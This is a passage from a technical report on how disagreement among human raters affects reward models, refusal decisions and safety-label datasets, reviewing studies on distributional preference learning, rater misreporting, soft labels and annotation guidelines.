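Pooled data should also be safe where all the standards agree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda theorem to show that if every hidden context favours the same option in a pair, the reward model will rank that pair correctly. This result again assumes that training can set each score freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simpler reward model, which only learns weights for a fixed set of features, can give the lower score to a response that every rater preferred. This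 can happen because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may rank that pair wrongly.

### Distributional preference learning

To expose hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, using only data on which response won each comparison. The range is meant to show how a response's value varies with the hidden context, so it should not shrink to a single score as the dataset grows. One version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The other predicts a bell curve. It is simpler than the model Zhang and colleagues built later because it has no cut-offs for ties or slight preferences and treats the scores of two responses as independent. The predicted share of raters who prefer response A to response B is therefore the chance that A's score is higher.

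The painkiller example shows how data on which response won can be enough to reveal a spread in scores. Everyone prefers the cautious answer to the refusal, so those two can have fixed scores, with the cautious answer's slightly higher. The full answer beats each of them 55% of the time, which no fixed score can produce. Giving it a 55% chance of a very high score and a 45% chance of a very low one reproduces all three win rates exactly. However, HH-RLHF has only two responses for each prompt, and a 55% win rate in a single pair doesn't show which response has the wide spread, so the model has to infer that from similar prompts.

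For a whole dataset, the researchers summarised the effect of hidden context as

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average scores}}{\text{variance of the average scores} + \text{average variance within the spreads}}$$

A value of 1 means the text of the responses accounts for all the variation, and a lower value suggests more hidden context.

| Training labels | Bell curve | Ten scores |
|---|---|---|
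| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, the pooled data had the lowest value, as it should. But a single value means little, since 0.53 was the value for pooled labels in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other. A developer would need data labelled by one standard as a baseline, but a developer with such data already knows about the problem. $r^2$ could also change without changing any prediction. Fang and colleagues later proved that adding a constant to the average scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and that constant could differ between prompts because raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

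### Choosing cautiously

The researchers also used the predicted spreads to make reward models more cautious. They ranked responses by their first-percentile score, which a response would exceed in 99% of hidden contexts, instead of their average score. This lowers the rank of responses that score well on average but very low in some contexts.

They tested this on 187 pairs of responses to adversarial prompts, which people write to get a chatbot to answer when it should refuse. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in about half of the pairs. A model trained on harmlessness labels did so in fewer than one in twenty, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher in about a quarter of the pairs.

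The distributional models did slightly worse than this when they ranked responses by average score, with a rate of nearly a third. Ranking by the first percentile cut the rate to a fifth for the bell-curve version and just over an eighth for the ten-score version. The distributional models picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts about 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label.

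The bell-curve version improved on the ordinary model by nine pairs, which could easily be chance. The ten-score version improved on it by about 22 pairs, which is more convincing. Both results are from 2023. The reward models were built on a small version of Llama 2, the responses came from the ChatGPT and Claude of that time, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores.

Caution also has a drawback that the helpfulness test could not detect, because the test used ordinary prompts, where few people would object to any answer. In the painkiller example, ranking by the first percentile puts the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last, which is the order the minority prefers. The result would be the same if only 2% of raters objected to the full answer. Letting so few raters block an answer may be sensible for requests about serious crimes, but it would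 make a chatbot refuse many reasonable questions about medicines. Caution also would not help the students who need Pell Grants, because a low percentile reflects the opinion of whoever likes a response least.

### Later work on hidden context

Conflicting instructions were easier to detect than disagreement between people. When Zhang and colleagues tested the bell-curve version, it detected disagreement between people barely better than chance.

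Another weakness is that a separate spread of scores for each response doesn't record who holds which view. Suppose two responses each get a low score from 45% of raters. Those raters may be the same people both times, or mostly different ones. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, argue that this difference matters when a system takes a series of actions, since one group could lose out at every step. They accept that it isn't a problem when a system chooses a single chatbot response.

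Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of reward functions, each meant to fit one group of raters, without being told who belongs to which group. The method starts with random candidates and goes through the raters' comparisons in random order. At each comparison, it keeps only the candidates that rank the pair as the rater did, unless none of them do. It repeats this with new random orders to fill a new pool, makes small random changes to the survivors and starts again. Different reward functions can therefore fit contradictory comparisons that would cancel out in a single function. The researchers report better results than existing methods in simulated robotics and in tests with language models.

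Finding such groups requires more than one judgement from each rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. According to Halpern and colleagues, however, two comparisons per rater are enough under certain conditions. The results rest on different assumptions, but both require knowing that several judgements came from the same person. Many datasets could easily meet that requirement if developers kept an anonymous identifier with each label, since paid raters usually label many items.

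Other researchers have tried to replace Borda's rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people prefer blue to red, but red has the higher Borda count. The paper argues for a rule that always selects any option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. A related method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer to those of any competing model.

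In the painkiller example, both methods would choose the full answer whether or not the refusal was an option. But majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when every rater is consistent. In that case, both methods are designed to spread their choices over several responses, so a user who repeated a question could get a different ruling each time.

### The incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by voting insincerely under Borda's rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain in the same way. In the painkiller example, raters who want the full answer to win could pretend to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer. If all of them did so, the cautious answer's Borda count would fall from 0.65 to 0.47 and the full answer would win with 0.53. More than 35% of all raters, or nearly two-thirds of those who prefer the full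 answer, would have to do this to change the winner, so one dishonest rater in a large pool would have very little effect.

Methods designed for raters with conflicting preferences can be more vulnerable to raters who misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one such method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater gains influence over everything else by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody cares about. They also proved that with $k$ raters, a method that leaves no incentive to lie can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average satisfaction. As a compromise, they estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median, which limits the influence of extreme reports. Under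 further assumptions, this leaves only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each rater supplies more data.

These proofs assume that raters care what the chatbot does and know how to influence it. Most contractors have little reason to care and no way of knowing what other raters chose. They are paid for their work and risk losing it if their labels look wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the problem as one of effort rather than bad intentions, which developers can address by monitoring raters and paying for quality. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst response is an exception, but that sounds more like sabotage than an attempt to get a particular ruling.

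Misreporting is a more serious risk when a few people supply most of the labels. At one stage of the HH-RLHF project, about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of the data. Raters may also misreport when they have a stake in the outcome, as they might if a company trained on its users' feedback about contested political questions. Keeping every rater's label would not expose dishonest raters, because a false label looks the same as a sincere minority view.

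## Whether label disagreement shows up in trained behaviour

The claim that disagreement among raters makes finished chatbots contradict themselves is still only a prediction. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which researchers varied only the amount of disagreement and then counted contradictory refusals on matched requests. The search did not cover older papers, so an earlier experiment may exist. The evidence is a formula that links score gaps to behaviour and a few experiments that each test one step between labels and rulings.

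### How training magnifies a small score gap

The previous section used an idealised formula for how strongly reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses. It follows from the usual training objective, which Shen, Chen and colleagues set out in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023). Leaving out an optional term, training tries to maximise the average of

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

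over the responses that the model writes. Here $r(y)$ is the reward score of a response $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model does, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. (In the previous section $\beta$ multiplied the score. Here it divides the score, so 0.1 corresponds to 10 there.)

To find the best possible model, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. For each unit moved, the average score rises by $r_A - r_B$, and the penalty rises by $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log ratios. At the optimum these cancel out, since otherwise a further move would help. Rearranging gives

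$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The optimal model therefore weights each response by its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a full answer to the painkiller question and 40% prefer a refusal. If the developer keeps every vote, the best-fitting score gap is 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to answer or refuse, the trained model answers 98% of the time.

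The score gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, which are 3 to 2, and the formula raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the model would answer 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who favoured answering. It would answer 69% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.5 and 88% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.2.

A small $\beta$ makes the ruling on any one prompt stable, but it can also make the rulings on two wordings of the same question contradict each other almost every time. The starting model gives different rulings on two runs of the same prompt half of the time, while the trained model does so only about 3% of the time. If the user words the question differently and the reward model's gap for that wording is 0.41 in favour of refusing, the trained model would refuse 98% of the time. The two wordings would then get opposite rulings about 97% of the time.

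Disagreement among raters matters here because it leaves a smaller gap, which something else can reverse more easily. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a change of wording lowers the gap by 0.5 and $\beta$ is still 0.1.

| Raters who prefer the full answer | Score gap | Model answers in full | After the change of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | 28% |
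| 75% | 1.10 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 2.94 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same shift reverses the ruling when raters are closely divided and makes almost no difference when most of them agree.

The starting model can have a similar effect. Suppose two wordings get the same score gap of 0.41, but the starting model is evenly balanced on the first and refuses the second 99% of the time. After training, it answers the first 98% of the time and the second only 37%. If 95% of raters had preferred the full answer, training would have overridden the starting model's tendency on both.

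With no penalty, the model can switch abruptly from one response to another. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves this by starting with two actions that earn the same reward and adding a bonus, however small, to the second. The optimal model then always takes the second action, even if it previously took the first or split its choices evenly. With $\beta$ above zero, the change is continuous but can still be steep. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the share of raters who prefer the full answer rises from 45% to 55%, the rate at which the model answers rises from 12% to 88%.

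These figures describe fully optimised training, but real training stops before the optimum, and a developer who rescales the scores changes what a given $\beta$ means. The table also assumes that the reward model has learned a small gap for contested cases, whereas Zhang and colleagues found gaps of about 0.7 for both contested and agreed pairs in models trained on every MultiPref vote. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of that size would produce a nearly fixed ruling whether or not raters agreed. Whether the chatbot contradicts itself depends on whether the reward model favours the same ruling when the wording changes, which an average gap doesn't show.

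### Models trained on different ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained models on the same responses while varying whose ratings they used and how they combined them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses that a chatbot without safety filtering gave to prompts related to gender. Participants gave separate ratings for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. The 1,761 items had about three raters each, and the raters gave different scores on 85% of them.

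The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the equation above in reverse, treating the change in the odds between two responses as their score gap, and adjusts the language model until those gaps fit the raters' choices. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. On a sample of 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.

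Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on average. Emotional awareness, which GPT-4o-mini scored as 0 or 1, was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white raters' ratings than on Black raters'. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so the differences don't come from the amount of data. They are small but statistically significant, and they show that differences between groups' standards can carry over into trained models. Each model still learned from raters who often disagreed, with agreement within groups of only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale similar to kappa.

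The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Ali and colleagues built five training sets from all the raters' toxicity ratings and compared models fine-tuned on each set with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
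| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses it.

The amount of data is another possible explanation. Keeping every rating gave the models about 5,500 ratings to learn from, while using one label per item gave them about 1,760. Raters fully agreed on only about 260 items. The researchers don't report matching the training sets by size. In theory, majority labels should have changed the models more, because merging votes exaggerates the majority's preference, but they changed them less.

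Data size can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging also leaves one label per item and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority vote probably did worse because it works badly with three raters on a five-point scale. If they answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", each answer has one vote and the label is a random pick from the three, whereas averaging gives "neutral". This would also explain why majority vote did hardly better than using a single rater. The experiment is good evidence against majority voting on a scale like this, but weaker evidence for keeping every rating, because averaging did almost as well even though it hides how far raters disagreed.

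Much of the fall in toxicity may not have depended on toxicity ratings. Training models only on ratings of emotional awareness reduced their toxicity by about 0.146, the same as training them on one toxicity rating per item. Perhaps almost any training towards responses people liked would have made these unfiltered models more polite.

Ali and colleagues also pooled the toxicity and emotional-awareness labels in one dataset. Models trained on it reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for models trained on toxicity labels alone, and were no better on emotional awareness than models trained on emotional-awareness labels alone. This fits the previous section's account of conflicting standards. Raters had also called about a fifth of the emotionally aware responses toxic, so the two sets of labels sometimes favoured opposite responses.

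The training method mattered even more than the choice between training on the majority vote and training on every rating. On the same pooled labels, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two points and dropped the neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242, even though the raters and their opinions were the same. So if two models behave differently, a developer can't assume that differences between raters are the cause.

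None of these results measures contradictory rulings. A model that is mildly rude in every reply can have the same average toxicity as one that is abusive in a few replies and polite in the rest. The researchers also had the models always choose the most likely next word, which removes most variation between runs, and they did not compare responses to reworded prompts. The experiment shows that the way researchers handle disagreement can change a trained model, but not whether it makes the model more consistent.

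### Chatbots trained with a more consistent reward model

Shen and colleagues tested a later step, from the reward model to the chatbot. They collected pairs of similar questions with different right answers. One pair asks for the three primary colours, first in the subtractive colour model and then in the additive one. A reward model passes if it scores the right answer to a question above the right answer to the similar question. Standard reward models built on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, passed 53.6% of the time across four datasets, hardly better than guessing. People passed 82.8% of the time.

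Extra training on such pairs raised the reward models' pass rate to 64.2%. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%, so the usual test would have barely shown the change. The researchers then trained two chatbots on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. One was trained with a standard reward model and the other with a more consistent one. Human raters judged the chatbots' answers to 500 new questions.

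| Reward model used in training | Relevance | Usefulness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| More consistent | 92.2% | 57.8% | 50.0% |

Only the difference in usefulness was statistically significant. The chatbot trained with the more consistent reward model also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test that GPT-4 grades out of ten. It scored 3.89 against 3.44 for single questions and 3.18 against 2.39 for longer exchanges.

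One of the printed answers is a small example of a contradictory ruling. A user asked whether "lemonade" is countable and whether one can ask for "a lemonade". The chatbot trained with the standard reward model said that one can't refer to a single glass that way, but then gave "Could you please bring me a lemonade with my meal?" as the correct sentence for a restaurant. The other chatbot said that the word is usually uncountable but that people can use it to mean a glass of lemonade.

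The results support the claim that faults in a reward model can carry over to the chatbot even when ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal them. They don't show that rater disagreement causes those faults, because the researchers didn't vary the level of disagreement. The extra training examples may also have helped in ways unrelated to consistency, and the models and their scores are far below today's standard.

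The word "consistent" also has a different meaning here. Shen and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to differences that should change the answer, but a safety policy also requires models not to respond to differences that shouldn't. A reward model that did not use the question at all would do no better than chance on their test, yet it would give an answer about painkillers the same score however the user phrased the question.

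A side result is more relevant to contested labels. On two datasets in which people had graded several responses to each prompt, reward scores varied more when those responses had received similar grades. Under the formula above, a small error in the scores is most likely to reverse the ruling in these cases.

### Different verdicts from the same labels

Some inconsistency would remain even if raters never disagreed. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* with toxicity classifiers, small language models that mark a text as toxic or not. They trained a classifier 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech and harmless statements, and changed only the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the classifier's last layer and the order of the training examples.

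After discarding the less accurate runs, the researchers had 35 classifiers. At least two of these gave conflicting verdicts on 34.2% of test texts from four datasets of toxic and harmless speech. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different classifier and the Jigsaw dataset, they kept 16 classifiers, which conflicted on 23.9% of texts.

These percentages depend on the number of classifiers compared, because a text counts as disagreed on if even one of the 35 classifiers labels it differently from the rest. Two randomly chosen ToxiGen classifiers disagreed on only 8.3% of texts, and two Jigsaw classifiers on 6.9%. These pairwise rates are more useful to a developer who is replacing one version of a classifier with another.

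Gomez and colleagues overstate the inconsistency when they compare the conflicting verdicts to a judge flipping a coin. If the verdicts on the contested texts had been coin flips, two classifiers would have disagreed on half of those texts. The figures imply that they disagreed on about a quarter, which corresponds to a typical split of about 5 verdicts against 30. Most contested texts therefore had a usual verdict, but a text's author could still receive the opposite one, depending on which classifier the company deployed.

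All the classifiers in a set were trained on the same labels, so differences in labels can't explain why one marked a text as toxic and another didn't. Many different classifiers can fit the same training data. The ToxiGen classifiers reproduced 98% of their training labels on average and were 83% to 87% accurate on new ToxiGen texts, but they made different mistakes.

Unfamiliar material probably increased the conflict. The published classifier used as a reference was 83% accurate on ToxiGen but only 58% to 68% accurate on the other three datasets. The ToxiGen classifiers conflicted on 28.6% of the ToxiGen test texts, compared with 32% to 34% of texts in those other datasets. The full set of 20 Jigsaw classifiers conflicted on only 4.7% of the texts in WikiDetox, a collection of Wikipedia comments that was part of their training data, while the full set of 40 ToxiGen classifiers conflicted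 on 26.5%.

The researchers also checked whether the classifiers conflicted on the same texts as people did. They used WikiDetox and Measuring Hate Speech because both datasets keep each rater's label. They called a text clear if all its raters gave the same label and unclear otherwise. The classifiers conflicted more on unclear texts, but they also conflicted on some clear ones.

The division into clear and unclear is rough. WikiDetox texts have between 8 and 46 raters, so one careless person could make a text unclear. Some texts in Measuring Hate Speech have only one rater, so they would count as clear by default. Some of the conflict on "clear" texts in that dataset may therefore involve texts that a second rater would have labelled differently. This is much less likely in WikiDetox, where at least eight people had to agree.

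The link with human disagreement has two plausible explanations. Some texts may simply be hard for both people and classifiers to judge. Or inconsistent labels on similar training texts may leave the boundary between toxic and harmless poorly defined, so that the seed determines which side a new text falls on. In the second case, label disagreement would contribute to the conflict even though the seed produced the difference between any two classifiers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers never changed the labels.

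It also tests only one sort of inconsistency, between models trained under the same rules. Each classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, and the researchers did not test whether it gave matching verdicts on two wordings of one statement. (Conflict between chatbots that follow a written specification is a separate matter, since those models may differ in much more than a seed.)

### The nearest experiment with refusals

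Other studies of labels do not examine how a chatbot trained on them behaves. Oesterling and colleagues warn that conflict between AI raters casts doubt on the consistency of training signals, but they did not train a chatbot on the conflicting labels.

The closest experiment is in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), which trained the same model on two sets of labels for the same pairs of responses. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, helped produce both sets. For the first set, it only recorded facts, such as whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions and whether a response was a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turned these facts into verdicts such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and the response with the better verdict was labelled as preferred. For the second set, Llama judged the responses directly.

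Their main model, trained on the rule-based labels, refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts, averaged over five seeds. The researchers call the comparison between the two sets of labels exploratory, and the rule-based system selected the pairs of responses for both. Refusal rates also don't measure how often two models give opposite rulings, because two models can refuse different prompts at the same rate. Two of the ToxiGen classifiers disagreed on 8.3% of texts with no change of labels. A researcher would therefore have to compare individual rulings across several seeds before attributing a difference to the labels.

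Lyu and Rahmani changed who or what produced the labels, not how much raters disagreed. Their method removes one source of contradictory labels, because Llama interprets each prompt once and all responses to that prompt share the interpretation. However, the system stores interpretations by exact wording, so if a user rephrases the painkiller question, Llama interprets it again, possibly differently.

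A direct test could start with two training sets that contain the same responses and requests, with each request worded two ways. In the first set, a panel of three raters would label each request, and both wordings would get that label. In the second, a separate panel of three would label each wording. Where raters are split 60 to 40, about 46% of requests in the second set would get opposite labels on their two wordings. Both sets would have the same number of labels and the same expected share favouring refusal.

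The researchers would then train several models on each set, using different seeds, and send them new requests, each in two wordings. Sending each wording many times would separate random variation between runs from stable contradictions between wordings. If models trained on the second set contradicted themselves more often, by more than the variation between seeds, the inconsistent labels would be the cause. The experiment need not use much data, since Lyu and Rahmani trained their main model on only 465 pairs of responses.

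## Keeping every rater's label or enforcing one reading of the policy

A developer who suspects that contradictory labels are making a chatbot inconsistent can keep all the labels and train on the disagreement, or try to prevent disagreement by giving raters one reading of the policy to apply. Researchers have built methods for both. The developer still has to decide what to do when people are split under the first approach, and whose reading to write down under the second.

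### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the position that datasets should preserve raters' differing labels. In 2015 Lora Aroyo, later one of the creators of DICES, and Chris Welty argued against the idea that every item has one true label. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues developed this criticism into a general programme, which they called data perspectivism, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021; later version by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023). They also apply it to tasks that aren't matters of opinion, such as grading slides of ovarian cancer, where pathologists agree with a kappa of only 0.25.

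Their recommendations add to the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online statement whose signatories ask researchers to release datasets with each rater's individual labels. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Without those labels, nobody could have measured how reward models handle pairs of responses on which raters disagreed.

Basile and colleagues distinguish a weak form of perspectivism from a strong one. In the weak form, researchers collect many opinions on each item but still reduce them to one label, perhaps by a weighted vote or a meeting of experts. In the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and testing.

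The weak form can discard the cases that matter most here. One method on their list collects labels from at least 12 raters and drops the item unless the majority is statistically significant. With 12 raters and the usual 5% significance level, at least 10 must agree. If 60% of the pool would call a response unsafe, about 91% of panels would not reach that level of agreement, so the developer would drop most such items and the chatbot would have to extrapolate from clearer ones.

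### Soft labels

Suppose five raters judge a response and three call it unsafe. Majority vote labels the response "unsafe", which gives the classifier a training target of 1. A soft label uses the share of "unsafe" votes as the target, 0.6, so the training penalty is lowest when the classifier predicts a 60% chance of "unsafe".

A developer can get the same result without a new method by copying the item five times and labelling three copies "unsafe" and two "safe". The average penalty is identical if every item has the same number of raters. Basile and colleagues list copying as a weak perspectivist method and soft labels as a strong one, but elsewhere they describe copying as the easiest way to be a strong perspectivist. In practice, the two forms of perspectivism differ in whether the training formula uses the raters' votes.

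*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels suit classifiers because a classifier already outputs a set of probabilities. Soft labels train the classifier to predict the share of people who object, whereas majority labels make its probabilities exaggerate the larger side's share, as they do in reward models.

A soft label from five raters is still a rough estimate. If only 40% of the pool would say "unsafe", a majority of a five-person panel will say it 32% of the time. These errors tend to average out in training, because the classifier learns from many similar items, but they remain if a developer uses the soft labels to test the classifier item by item. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) say in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a representative spread of views takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. They mention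 a toxicity study that had 641 raters but only 15 texts.

### A separate output for each rater

A soft label also doesn't record which rater cast which vote. Suppose raters A, B and C would call two equivalent requests unsafe, and D and E would call both safe. A, B and D label the first request, and the majority votes "unsafe". C, D and E label the second, and the majority votes "safe". The merged labels contradict each other although no rater was inconsistent. Soft labels would reduce the contradiction, with targets of 0.67 and 0.33 for "unsafe", but wouldn't remove it.

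In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani and colleagues identify this problem in hate-speech data, where a majority vote can label one sentence hateful and a similar sentence harmless. Their model has shared layers trained on the whole dataset and a separate output for each rater, trained only on the items that person labelled. It predicts how each rater would label a new text.

In the example, the model would predict all five votes on both requests. If the predictions were right, each request would have a 3 to 2 majority for "unsafe". The developer can still take a majority vote, but now does so after the prediction and counts the same people every time.

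Across seven subjective tasks, the method matched or outperformed the models that Davani and colleagues compared it with. The spread of its predicted votes also tracked real disagreement better than the usual estimates of a model's uncertainty. These results are some evidence on whether it's better to predict the majority's label or to predict each rater's label and then take the majority, a question Basile and colleagues had left open.

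The method needs an identifier for each rater and a fair number of labels from each. It doesn't distinguish a rater's settled view from a whim, and it becomes hard to manage with thousands of contractors. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group. The group models took fewer resources than individual models and performed better than both individual models and majority voting. One possible reason for the better performance is that a group supplies more labels to learn from than a person does, so its members' whims partly cancel out.

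### What to do at 0.6

A developer who knows that only 60% of raters would call a response unsafe, rather than 95%, can send it to a specialist, collect more labels, or check whether the policy covers it. But the chatbot still has to answer, hedge or refuse, and the percentage doesn't determine which it should do.

One way to choose is to compare the costs of mistakes. Let $c_A$ be the cost of answering when the response is unsafe and $c_R$ the cost of refusing when it is safe. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

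$$p > \frac{c_R}{c_A + c_R}$$

Whether the chatbot should refuse when $p$ is 0.6 depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the labels don't measure. If answering wrongly is three times as bad as refusing wrongly, the chatbot should refuse whenever $p$ is above 0.25, so it should refuse here. If refusing wrongly is twice as bad as answering wrongly, the threshold is 0.67, and the chatbot should answer.

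The formula also assumes that $p$ is the probability of a fact. That makes sense for a cancer slide, where the raters may be wrong about what is there. If raters disagree about the packet-limit response because they have different views of acceptable risk, then 0.6 is the share of people who object, and no hidden fact will prove them right or wrong. The developer then has to weigh one group's objection against another's wish for an answer. (Jury learning, which lets a developer specify whose votes count, addresses part of this choice.)

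Keeping every rater's label doesn't make the rulings consistent either. With a threshold of 0.5, two wordings of the same request that the model scores at 0.48 and 0.52 get opposite rulings. If the chatbot hedged on scores near the threshold, the difference between those rulings would be smaller, but similar wordings could still be treated differently at either edge of the hedging range. And if the chatbot refused a request 60% of the time because 60% of raters had labelled it unsafe, two users who sent the identical question would often get different rulings. To make the rulings consistent, someone has to choose a rule for split cases, and the classifier has to place equivalent requests on the same side of it.

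### Telling raters to apply one reading

Röttger and colleagues think the choice should come before labelling starts. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so the dataset is a survey of those views. In prescriptive labelling, raters set their own views aside and apply one standard, which the guidelines spell out. Neither is better in general. A researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company needs prescriptive ones to enforce a content policy.

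A review of 11 datasets on abusive language criticizes those that neither keep every rater's label nor enforce one reading of the policy. One dataset gave raters 11 detailed criteria, but these included whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which raters could only judge for themselves. The HH-RLHF dataset seems to have the same fault, because its crowdworkers applied their own ideas of harm, as in a survey, but their labels were used to train one chatbot to one standard.

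To show how much instructions matter, the researchers had 60 people in the UK label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. A panel of three had previously disagreed about every post. The researchers randomly assigned the 60 raters to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
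| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Under the one-sentence definition, a post was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members. Raters given this definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions, and mostly the same posts caused disagreement in both sets of raters. Criteria therefore made little difference until they were detailed.

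The published figures imply that one of the two labels made up roughly 80% of the total in every group. The guidelines therefore didn't push nearly every post into one category, which could also have raised agreement.

If two raters each judge one of two equivalent posts, their labels will conflict about as often as two raters disagree about the same post. Detailed guidelines cut this rate from 26% to 6% on posts that the researchers had chosen because people disagreed about them. This comparison is close to the relabelling test that Oesterling and colleagues left for future work.

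The test can't show whether the raters' own views changed, because someone in the third group may have followed a rule while thinking it wrong. Nor does agreement show that the raters read the guidelines as intended, since 20 people can share a misreading. The experiment also covers only one policy and posts of at most 140 characters. People writing a policy for a chatbot's replies to medical questions would have more to anticipate. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgement.

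How a developer should handle disagreement also depends on the instructions raters received. If they were asked to apply a rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it was unclear, and a majority vote can reasonably remove occasional mistakes. If they were asked for their opinions, a majority vote discards the data the survey was meant to collect.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters for prescriptive datasets rarely record which guideline they applied, so nobody can later match labels to rules. It proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each item. Two raters who both marked a reply unsafe might have relied on different rules, in which case changing one rule should alter only one of their labels.

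### Asking about facts and asking for a verdict

Even with a fixed rule, the wording of the question affects the labels. A developer might ask raters whether a reply breaks the policy, or ask whether it contains certain things and let a computer apply the policy to their answers. The two methods ought to give the same result.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four simple codes, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Each was tested on 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people judged each item under each of two conditions.

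One set of raters never saw the code. They answered yes or no when asked if each of the three features was present, and one "yes" counted as a violation. The other set read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict.

Labels from raters who were asked only about features yielded more violations in all four settings. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and under 8 for clothes and comments. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Telling the feature-only raters what the judgement was for, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", did not close the gap.

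Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgement. A rater who wrongly says that a dog is large has only described it badly, but wrongly saying that it breaks the rules may harm its owner, so in close cases the rater says "no violation".

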